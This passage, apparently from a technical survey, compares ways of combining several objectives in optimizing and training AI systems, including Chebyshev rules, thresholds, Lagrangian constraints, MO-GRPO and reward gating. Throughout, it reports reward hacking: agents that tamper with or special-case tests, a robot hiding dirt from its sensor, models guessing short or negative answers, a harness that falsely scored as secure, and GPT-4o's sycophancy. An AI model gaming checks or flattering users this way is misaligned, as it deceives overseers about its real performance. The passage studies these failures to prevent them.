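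The Chebyshev rule picks the balanced agent in the example. With (90, 90) as the reference point and equal weights, that agent's largest shortfall is 40, and each of the others has a shortfall of 70. Designers can reach any point on a front of any shape by changing the weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) points out that the rule may also return candidates that are not on the front, as in A's tie with D. Breaking ties by total score would prevent this but would always choose D.

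In *Which Model for Which Role?*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much weighted sums miss in practice. They studied systems in which several language models play different roles, such as planner and solver. On eight benchmarks, they had quality and cost figures for every combination of models under consideration. They identified the combinations on the Pareto front that a weighted sum can find, which are those that maximize quality minus $\lambda$ times cost for some price $\lambda$.

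On all eight benchmarks, those combinations kept more than 99.9% of the front's hypervolume, the volume of score space that the front dominates. On HotpotQA, they included only 6 of the 15 combinations on the front. Dropping the other nine reduced the hypervolume by 0.00066, on scales from 0 to 1, although the most distant of the nine was 0.07 from the nearest remaining combination. On two other benchmarks, a weighted sum could find the whole front.

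So for quality and cost, the dents in the front are shallow, and a team that uses a weighted sum loses little by this measure. On HotpotQA, though, it loses more than half of the options, and someone with a fixed budget might have wanted one of them. The study didn't include a safety score or look for exploits, so it provides little evidence about fronts with a cheating agent at one end.

The Chebyshev rule has its own weakness, because an exploit can change the winner by moving the reference point. In the table above, C finishes last, but its 99 sets the target for accuracy. B misses that target by 29 points, while A and D miss the economy target by 25, so A and D tie for first. If the team removed C, the accuracy target would drop to D's 85, B's largest shortfall would be 15, and B would win.

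Fixing the reference point in advance would avoid this, but the best achievable scores are often unknown. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must adapt to different preferences, used a moving estimate instead. In its experiments, a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule worked best on strongly non-convex fronts.

### Searching with many sets of weights

Designers who don't want to commit to one set of weights can search with many at once, an approach called decomposition. *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) lists it alongside dominance-based algorithms such as NSGA-II and algorithms that rank whole sets of solutions. The best-known decomposition algorithm is MOEA/D. According to Li's *Decomposition Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021), mathematical programmers had long used decomposition, but researchers in evolutionary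 search had not properly studied it until MOEA/D appeared.

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, used MOEA/D to improve the harnesses of coding agents. Their version works like this:

1. It spreads sets of weights evenly over the possible trade-offs. Each set defines a subproblem with its own Chebyshev rule.
2. It stores the best harness so far for each subproblem.
3. For each subproblem, a language model studies the stored harness's failures and writes a modified version.
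4. It scores the new harness on every objective and moves the reference point if the harness has set a record.
5. It compares the new harness with those stored for neighbouring subproblems, and replaces up to two that do worse under their own weights.

At the end, Yu and colleagues chose one harness with the lowest-score rule.

Decomposition keeps trade-off exploits for much the same reason that a Pareto comparison does. With the reference point from the table, C has the smallest weighted shortfall of the five agents when accuracy's weight exceeds about 0.71 and the other objectives share the rest. A subproblem with those weights would store C and continue modifying it. The designers can leave out such weights, just as they can remove reference points from NSGA-III.

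Yu and colleagues also compared several rules for accepting a new harness. The agents had to fill in missing code in real software projects. One score was the share of tasks on which the code passed its functional tests, and the other was the share on which it blocked a known attack.

| Rule for accepting a new harness | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
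| Functional score only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Hard constraint | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| MOEA/D with the Chebyshev rule | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

There were only 30 tasks, so MOEA/D's lead over the weighted sum in the last column is two tasks. Its lead in security is six tasks. The weighted sum accepts a gain in one score that outweighs the loss in the other, whereas the Chebyshev rule prioritizes whichever score is further behind. But the rest of the system mattered at least as much as the rule. Without two of its other components, the Chebyshev search scored 63.3% in the last column.

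These figures come from the tasks the search ran on, and a search can overfit to its tasks. For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran the self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine with both objectives merged into one reward. It gained 20 security points on the search tasks but none on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash. One version it produced assumed that every task contained the same type of memory error. The MOEA/D system gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the unfamiliar ones.

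In another variant, the language model could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any harness whose functional score didn't fall. The winning harness scored 100% for both working code and security, so it would have ranked first under every rule in this section. But when the researchers read its output, they found that the code was not secure.

### Thresholds and priority orders

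A minimum safety score of 70 removes C, because no accuracy score can make up for the 50 safety points it lacks. The threshold also separates C from F, the honest but expensive agent that scored 99 for accuracy, 5 for economy and 70 for safety. With equal weights, both agents total 174. The lowest-score rule gives F a 5 and C a 20, so it ranks the agent that tampers higher. The threshold keeps F, which then wins on accuracy. A team that cared about running costs would have to add a second threshold for economy.

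F only just passes, so a small measurement error that lowered its score would have led to its rejection. This risk grows as designers add thresholds. The threshold also doesn't reject D, whose safety score is 90. It wouldn't reject C either if C's safety score rose to 70, and C's accuracy score of 99 would then put it ahead of every agent except F.

A minimum threshold gives no credit for safety above the minimum. Yu and colleagues say this is why the hard constraint did poorly, leaving security only 3.3 points higher than with no search. Once a harness met the required level, nothing in the search favored a more secure one. In their words, the constraint acted as "a target rather than a direction". That is acceptable if the designers know what level is safe enough. If they guess the level, a search will tend to produce systems that barely meet it.

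A priority order, also called a lexicographic order, compares candidates on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. It sets no minimum score. With safety first and accuracy second, A and D tie at 90 on safety, and D wins on accuracy. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that under such an order even the smallest gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second, and that no single number can represent the order.

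This means that exploiting a lower objective can't help a system beat a rival unless the two tie on every higher objective, which is attractive if safety comes first. But real measurements rarely tie exactly. If A's safety score were 90.1 and D's were 90.0, A would win by luck, and accuracy would hardly ever affect the outcome. Designers therefore often combine the two ideas by treating all scores above a threshold as equal before comparing the next objective.

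Both kinds of order have been hard to use in reinforcement learning. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for strict priority orders, proves that they converge to the best policy, and uses them to impose safety constraints. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the earlier methods it examines as heuristics that have no guarantees and sometimes fail to reach the goal.

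### Softer worst-case rules

The lowest-score rule needs no weights, but a given score must represent the same level of performance on every objective. Adding 15 points to every agent's economy score would not change the ranking under any weighted sum. Under the lowest-score rule, it would raise A and D from 60 to 75 and leave B at 70, so B would lose first place. The rule also ignores every score except the lowest, which makes it crude when there are many objectives.

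Smith and colleagues tested compromises between the lowest score and the sum. They pass each score through a curve that is steep at low values and flat at high ones, then add up the results. Their most successful curve, called SFELLA, is

$$f(s) = \begin{cases} \ln(s+1) & \text{if } s > 0,\\ 1 - e^{-s} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the coding agents this gives B 13.21, D 13.08, A 13.02, E 12.61 and C 11.68. The drop in safety from 90 to 20 lowers C's total by 1.47, while the rise in accuracy from 85 to 99 adds only 0.15. Even with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, D narrowly beats C. Under the curve, each point of safety lost lowers the total by more than the last, so a trade-off exploit needs larger and larger gains to offset further damage. The curve still ranks D above A.

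Smith and colleagues trained agents in four small grid worlds. The agents received one reward for finishing the task quickly and another for not disturbing their surroundings. To measure true quality, the researchers used a separate score that the agents never saw, which deducted points for harm that remained at the end.

In the Sokoban world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can quickly push it down into a corner, which is irreversible, or take more steps to push it aside, which lets the agent put it back. The researchers compared an unweighted sum, SFELLA and a thresholded priority order with safety first. They also multiplied one reward or the other by a constant to test whether the units affected the results. The table gives the hidden score after training. The best score is 40, and −4 fits the route that leaves the box in the corner.

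| Change of units | Sum | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 4.4 | 40 |
| Task reward × 0.01 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Task reward × 0.1 | −4 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Task reward × 100 | −4 | 3.0 | 40 |
| Safety reward × 0.1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Safety reward × 10 | −4 | 40 | 40 |
| Safety reward × 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The sum succeeded only when safety counted a hundred times more than in the original units. SFELLA needed a smaller correction. The threshold rule worked in every version except the one that shrank the safety reward, presumably because the threshold stayed the same, so the agent's violations no longer fell below it. Changing the units of the task reward made no difference because the rule uses that reward only to compare options that already meet the safety threshold.

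In two of the other worlds, SFELLA and the threshold rule both reached the best hidden score and the sum fell well short. In the fourth, all three did about equally well. SFELLA usually learned faster than the threshold rule. In a world where the agent had to carry bottles that could drop and break, SFELLA averaged 6.54 during training, compared with 1.81 for the threshold rule. Early in training the agent made many random moves, so any action that would finish the job carried an unacceptable risk of breaking something. The agent with the threshold sometimes stopped making progress until the random moves became rarer.

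The safety reward in these worlds fell whenever an agent caused the disturbance, so the experiments are a fair test of how the rules handle trade-off exploits. They don't test exploits that cause harm without lowering the safety reward, because the agents had no way to do that.

### Constraints during training

Designers can build a minimum level into training instead of applying it to finished candidates. Many developers approximate this with a fixed penalty, minimizing the main loss plus a coefficient times the amount of unwanted behaviour. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that this is the wrong default when a requirement must be met. The coefficient sets how heavily unwanted behaviour is penalized, but developers don't know how much of it will remain until training is over.

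Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left the average close to 50%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient, but each attempt requires a full training run. In another example, making a network use half of its parameters took seven runs.

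Sometimes no penalty coefficient works. In their simplest case, the goal is to minimize $\cos x$, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit. The possible trade-offs form a quarter circle, the curve on which *SURF* found only the end points with weighted sums. If the coefficient is below 1, the penalized problem has the same solution as if there were no limit. If it is above 1, the solution has $\sin x = 0$, which satisfies the limit by far more than necessary and gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$.

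The alternative they demonstrate, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the coefficient as training goes on. Let $g$ be the amount of unwanted behaviour, $\epsilon$ the limit and $\eta$ a step size. After each step, the method updates the coefficient $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(g - \epsilon)\bigr).$$

The coefficient rises while the system breaks the limit and falls when the system is well within it. On the classification task, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the 70% target, with 84% accuracy. The nearest fixed coefficient gave 74%. Computing time increased by about 5% and 2% in the two timed examples.

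Ramirez and colleagues also argue that minimum thresholds improve accountability. If a company lowers a safety coefficient, the change looks like ordinary tuning, but if it lowers the minimum safety score from 70 to 65, anyone who reads the specification can see that it has relaxed the requirement. The researchers accept that penalties suit mere preferences, that a system may meet a limit in training and break it later, and that the Lagrangian method can be unstable. On the quarter circle, the method converged only with an extra damping term.

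The method limits only measured behaviour, so, like a threshold, it misses violations that the safety measure doesn't detect. It may make matters worse if the safety measure is easy to game. While the system is over the limit, the coefficient keeps rising, which increases the reward for anything that improves the safety score, including fooling the safety test.

### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a penalty aimed at specific exploits. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can throw a rug over the dirt. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, including those covered by a rug. The true score counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

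Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts and found that their sensor scores were nearly the same. One policy covered all the dirt and averaged 24.0 on the sensor, with no deliveries. The other actually cleaned it up and averaged 23.9, with 3.6 deliveries.

Osei then trained two agents on a single layout, with 40 steps per episode. The first learned from the sensor's readings for 500 episodes. The second trained for 800 episodes and lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some.

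| Result after training | Sensor only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

Covering a cell gains one point on the sensor, so a penalty of 2 makes it a net loss. This is the kind of fixed penalty that Ramirez and colleagues criticize, although Osei calls the method constrained. It worked here because the designer knew how much each exploit could gain.

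The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second agent trained for longer, and half of each of its training batches came from recorded examples of honest cleaning, which the first agent never received. Osei writes that the second agent no longer abandoned dirt, but the reported penalty count of 1, with no covering, means it finished the episode with a unit of dirt still on board. Osei also reports that the first agent's sensor score rose by 2, but a grid with four dirty cells and a bin starts at 20, so the final score of 23 is a rise of 3.

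The theory is more interesting than the training result. In this world, every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or on board the robot at the end. Osei therefore proves that

$$\text{rise in sensor score} = \text{units delivered} + \text{penalized events}.$$

If training stopped the robot after $K$ penalized events, the rise in the sensor score could exceed the number of deliveries by at most $K$. Osei did not test this hard limit.

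The equation also shows that the set-up assumes the designer has a perfect measure of true quality. A designer who can count the penalized events can subtract them from the rise in the sensor score to get the number of deliveries. The guarantee also holds only if the list of exploits is complete. For example, if the robot could also raise its score by blocking the sensor's view, it could do so without delivering anything, and the penalty would not apply.

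## Training language models on several rewards at once

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, for example one for correct answers, one for brevity and one for correct formatting. A common method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's answers to the same prompt with each other. The model writes a group of answers, a scoring program gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and GRPO calculates the answer's advantage:

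$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, as Han, Chen and colleagues explain in *COPO* (2025).

Developers who train a model on several rewards usually add them up and calculate the advantage from the totals. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and can earn one point for being right and one for being short. One answer is right but long, two are short but wrong, and the last is long and wrong. The first three each total 1 and the last totals 0, which gives advantages of 0.58 and −1.73 respectively. Training then encourages each short wrong answer as strongly as the right one.

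*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. In the same example, the right answer would get a total advantage of 0.73 and each short wrong answer 0.42. The right answer now has the largest advantage, but the two short wrong answers together still have more, at 0.84.

### Why a sum favours the easier reward

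Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study a simple model with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. The language model can respond to a prompt in three ways, with these chances of earning each reward:

| Behaviour | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
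| Pursue the primary reward | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here $\eta$ measures how compatible the rewards are, and $\rho$ measures how often an attempt at the primary reward succeeds when it doesn't earn both rewards. The auxiliary behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward, but an attempt at the primary reward can fail.

A rule $f$ for combining rewards is symmetric if swapping the rewards doesn't change the result, as with an unweighted sum. Li and colleagues prove that under any such rule, GRPO eventually makes the model choose the auxiliary behaviour every time, even if it started out strongly favouring the primary one. The proof requires $\eta$ and $\rho$ to be below 1. The rule must also give more credit for one success than for none and never lower the total when a reward rises.

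The auxiliary behaviour's lead in expected reward is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr].$$

For example, if $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9, the auxiliary behaviour averages 1.1 points under a plain sum and the primary behaviour averages 1.01, even though the primary behaviour gets the right answer 91% of the time and the auxiliary behaviour gets it 10% of the time.

In a simulation with these values, the model initially produced the behaviour that earned the primary reward 45% of the time and the behaviour that earned the auxiliary reward 5% of the time. The primary behaviour became more common at first, so true quality rose, and anyone who stopped training then would have thought that summing the rewards worked. The auxiliary behaviour then took over, reaching 99% after about 10,000 steps.

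When the rewards are summed without weights, the auxiliary behaviour has the higher expected total, so any method that maximizes the total should learn it, not just GRPO. This can happen even when both rewards measure exactly what they are supposed to. Whether it counts as hacking depends on what the designers want. If they care only about the primary reward, it is hacking whenever $\rho$ is above 0. If they value the two rewards at $w_P$ and $w_A$, it is hacking only when $\rho w_P > w_A$.

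The theorem covers one prompt, three fixed behaviours and yes-or-no rewards, and it assumes that training follows the average update instead of updates from random samples. It also describes the final outcome of training, which may take very many steps to reach. With $\rho$ at 0.5, $\eta$ at 0.8 and an unfavourable start, the auxiliary behaviour needed a million steps to take over. If $\rho$ is exactly 1, so that the primary reward is just as reliable, whichever of the two behaviours is more common at the start takes over.

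The theorem doesn't cover scoring each answer by the lower of its two rewards, because that rule gives no credit for succeeding on only one. It covers MO-GRPO only in edge cases. In simulations with $\rho$ at 0.9 and groups of eight answers, the auxiliary behaviour took over under MO-GRPO when $\eta$ was below 0.18. Above that, the result depended on how the model behaved at the start.

Giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight may not reduce its influence, because GRPO can cancel the weight. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, two are short, and brevity has a weight of 0.1. The two short answers get 0.1 and the rest get 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each short answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would have with a weight of 0.001.

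Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. Li and colleagues found that when no answer could earn both rewards and $\rho$ was 0.2 or less, the auxiliary behaviour took over even when its reward had a thousandth of the primary reward's weight. When $\rho$ was at least 0.75, any weight below the primary reward's was small enough to prevent this. A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for some of them may fail on others.

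### Counting the extra reward only for correct answers

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is a gate, a kind of threshold rule applied to each answer. With correctness as the primary reward $R_P$ and brevity as the auxiliary reward $R_A$, the combined reward is

$$R_P \times \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda$ set to 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. They prove that in the same simple model, training with this form of reward settles on the primary behaviour from any starting point, for any positive $\lambda$, if $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1.

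The gate needs a primary reward. Designers often know which reward they care about most, but Li and colleagues also offer a test for choosing it. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure its drift, meaning how unlikely its answers would have been under the original model. The reward that causes the least drift becomes the primary one. They reason that a model exploiting a loophole will start producing answers it almost never gave before. In the maths experiments, the auxiliary rewards caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift as correctness, so the test picked correctness in every setting.

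However, a reward with low drift can still be a poor measure. The correctness rewards in these experiments came from known answers and test suites, and the gate is only as reliable as those checks. If a coding agent passed the tests by special-casing them, as D does in the earlier table, the gate would give it full credit for correctness and then a bonus for brevity.

### Results on maths problems

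Li and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, for 500 steps on hard maths problems. In one setting, the auxiliary reward went to answers shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, it went to negative answers, to imitate a known flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer, so this reward was almost incompatible with the reward for correctness.

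The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 new problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts. The constrained method adjusts the weight on the auxiliary reward during training.

| How the rewards were combined | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
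| Sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Constrained method | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

Training on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards shortened Qwen3-4B's answers to an average of nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. In one example, the smaller model had to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, but after training on the sum, it just answered 1.

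The 4B model trained on the sum of the two rewards scored highest on that sum. The share of correct answers plus the share of short ones was 1.21 for this model, 1.14 for the gated model and 0.70 for the model trained on correctness alone. This is a trade-off exploit, so the separate scores would have exposed it, but the training signal contained only the total.

The weights in a weighted sum are hard to choose in advance. With the negative-answer reward, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the 4B model but failed for the 1.7B model, which ended up giving negative answers almost every time. Other weights on the negative-answer reward, up to 0.5, also failed at 1.7B, and smaller weights only delayed the failure. With the brevity reward, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights failed at both sizes.

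Taking the lower of the two rewards gives no credit for short wrong answers, but it also gives none for long correct ones. A model that hasn't yet learned to write short solutions therefore gets nothing for solving problems at length, while a short guess gets credit when it happens to be right. The gate avoids this by giving half credit for any correct answer.

The constrained method required at least half of the answers to be short. Once the model met that target, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Yet Qwen3-4B never went back to longer answers, probably because GRPO can reinforce only answers that appear in the sampled group, and a model that always writes nine tokens never produces a worked solution. This experiment put the constraint on brevity, so it didn't test a constraint requiring a minimum level of correctness.

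Li and colleagues also adapted the Pareto-based method that Ba and colleagues designed for images, but left out the step that removes failing reward models. With brevity, it scored 0.151 at 1.7B and 0.203 at 4B, and with negative answers it scored below 0.05 at both sizes. In this version, every answer on the group's Pareto front gets the same top score. Neither a long correct answer nor a short wrong one dominates the other, so they score equally unless the group contains an answer that is both short and correct.

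On the 4B model, the gate shortened answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but pass@4 fell by about five points. With the gate, a third of answers were both correct and short, compared with 21% for the sum and 12% for correctness alone.

The length constraints were tight. Answers could have at most 512 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 497 before training, so many were probably cut off. Even after training on correctness alone, its answers averaged 310 tokens, so the 200-token target left little room for reasoning.

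### Programs, larger models and a third reward

The same problem appeared when the models wrote programs. They earned the primary reward for programs that passed every test, and the auxiliary reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds in one setting or 3 milliseconds in the other. Some correct programs could meet the 60-millisecond limit, but none met the 3-millisecond limit. The table shows pass@4 on 185 new problems.

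| How the rewards were combined | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness alone | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Sum | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.016 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Gate | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

In examples from the smaller model, training on the sum produced programs that printed a constant without reading the input. With the 60-millisecond reward, training with the gate kept accuracy at least as high as training on correctness alone did, and the programs ran 11% to 14% faster.

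Li and colleagues then rewarded the models for correctness, brevity and negative answers together. When the rewards were summed, both models learned first to be brief and then to give negative answers, until nearly every answer was a short negative number. Accuracy fell to about 2%, lower than before training. The third reward did not prevent gaming, because a short negative answer earned two of the three rewards even when it was wrong. With the gate, accuracy was 25.5% for the 1.7B model and 45.2% for the 4B model, compared with 31.0% and 50.3% when they were trained on correctness alone.

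Two Llama models also failed with the negative-answer reward under every rule tested except the gate. With the brevity reward, however, the Llama models got more than half of their answers right under some rules, because they learned to reason within the 128-token limit. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, summing the correctness and brevity rewards reduced accuracy from 0.708 to 0.579, a much smaller loss than on the 4B model.

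### Evidence that several rewards help

Ichihara and colleagues address a different fault in GRPO, which is that when it adds up rewards, the one that varies most has the most influence. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Under their method, MO-GRPO, both are 0.71.

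A test on translation from English used one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability scores varied more. After GRPO training, a Llama model earned a readability score of 0.99 on one Japanese translation by writing in simple English instead. When the target language was Chinese, 69% of the model's outputs after GRPO training were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% with MO-GRPO. A separate AI judge preferred the MO-GRPO translations to the original model's 72% of the time, but preferred the GRPO translations to the original model's only 33% of the time.

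But repairing the readability measure helped GRPO almost as much. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, the share of such text in GRPO's outputs fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. They also warn that giving the rewards equal influence can be a mistake when one matters more, as with safety and style.

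Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use almost the same method as MO-GRPO but also normalize across the whole batch of prompts. They point out that ordinary GRPO loses information. If one of two answers earns no rewards, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two. GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage for two rewards as for one.

In a test on using software tools, GDPO raised a small model's average accuracy to 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and correct formatting to 80.7% from 76.3%. Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a competition exam, were:

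| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counted only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counted only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO, but with the ordinary length reward it left the model slightly less accurate on this exam than before training. Training with GDPO improved accuracy only when the model could earn the length reward solely for correct answers, which is essentially the gate that Li and colleagues recommend. Liu and colleagues also found weights unreliable, since reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit.

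Evidence from image generation better fits the original hope that one reward will expose cheating on another. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. With GenEval alone, the generators often produced the right objects but left out the background. Adding the human-preference reward HPS brought back richer scenes.

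Liang and colleagues conclude that using several rewards delays hacking and makes it less severe, but doesn't eliminate it. They say shortcuts can still take over if training goes on long enough, and they recommend stopping early. They base this conclusion mainly on looking at images rather than counting exploits.

Part of the benefit may also come from slower progress. After 300 iterations, one of their generators scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on that reward alone and 0.924 when trained on three rewards. They observed that penalizing departures from the original generator only slowed hacking, since runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. Comparing single-reward and multi-reward runs at similar rewards would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra rewards themselves.

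### Why the results differ

MO-GRPO prevented hacking in translation but failed on maths and programming, probably because it corrects for differences in the rewards' scale but not in their difficulty. In the translation task, the models could already translate, and both rewards gave slightly higher scores to slightly better translations, so the models didn't have to master anything new to improve either score.

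In the experiments by Li and colleagues, only about 5% to 7% of the Qwen models' maths answers were correct before training. Short answers were even rarer, at 1% to 2%, but brevity was still easier to achieve because a model could learn to keep every answer short. Normalizing each reward separately can help a model start learning this shortcut, because if only one answer in a group of eight is short, it gets an advantage of 2.65 for brevity.

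The models in the GDPO study were much stronger at the start. DeepSeek-R1-7B already answered 94% of the questions correctly on MATH, a problem set easier than AIME. Even so, when Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model from the same family, it maximized the length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. Its correctness then recovered, probably because the model could still solve many problems within the length limit.

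It also matters whether one answer can earn every reward. No correct program could earn the 3-millisecond reward, but a response can include reasoning and stay within 4,000 tokens, and an image can contain the right objects and look good. In the GDPO study's coding experiment, the third reward was for code that ran without errors, which code must do to pass its tests. Adding it reduced the share of programs with such errors on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of tests passed stayed at about 66%.

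Compatible rewards can still be gamed, though. Short correct answers existed in the brevity experiment, and the gated models found many of them, but training on the sum of the rewards still led to guessing. HPS helped the image generators because it gave lower scores to the shortcut that GenEval had rewarded. The brevity reward doesn't penalize wrong answers, and it favors guessing, which is the quickest way to produce them. An extra reward is more likely to prevent gaming if exploiting the other rewards lowers it, as the case for separate scores assumes.

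The length of training can change the conclusion too. Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on the sum of correctness and negative answers, matched the model trained on correctness alone for most of the run, but then its accuracy fell to 0.044. In the GDPO study, the 1.5B model's correctness under GRPO began to decline only after about 400 of 500 steps. The image generators trained for 300 iterations, so their results don't rule out failure in a longer run, which Liang and colleagues expect.

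### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which an added reward seems to have weakened an existing safeguard. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

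OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also pushed the model directly towards sycophancy.

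OpenAI doesn't say how it combined the signals, but MO-GRPO's formula shows how dilution can happen. With $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 with two rewards and 0.50 with four. Each added reward therefore reduces the influence of the others, unless the designers raise the weights on the ones that matter most.

This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. OpenAI didn't report training the same model without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

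OpenAI's checks before release also failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when other measurements look good.

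## Selecting by hypervolume and other set indicators

Training methods such as GRPO reward one answer at a time. A search that keeps many candidates can instead score the whole set, using a formula called an indicator. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* distinguishes unary indicators, which give one set a number, from binary indicators, which measure how much better one set is than another. With a unary indicator, a candidate's value is how much the set's score would drop without it.

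### Hypervolume

Hypervolume, the volume of score space that a set dominates, is measured from a chosen reference point $r$. For a set $S$ with $m$ objectives,

$$H(S) = \text{volume of } \bigcup_{x \in S} [r_1, s_1(x)] \times \dots \times [r_m, s_m(x)].$$

With three objectives, each candidate fills a box that stretches from the reference point to its own scores. Where boxes overlap, the shared space counts once. A candidate's exclusive contribution is the space that only its own box fills:

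$$H(S) - H(S \setminus \{x\}).$$

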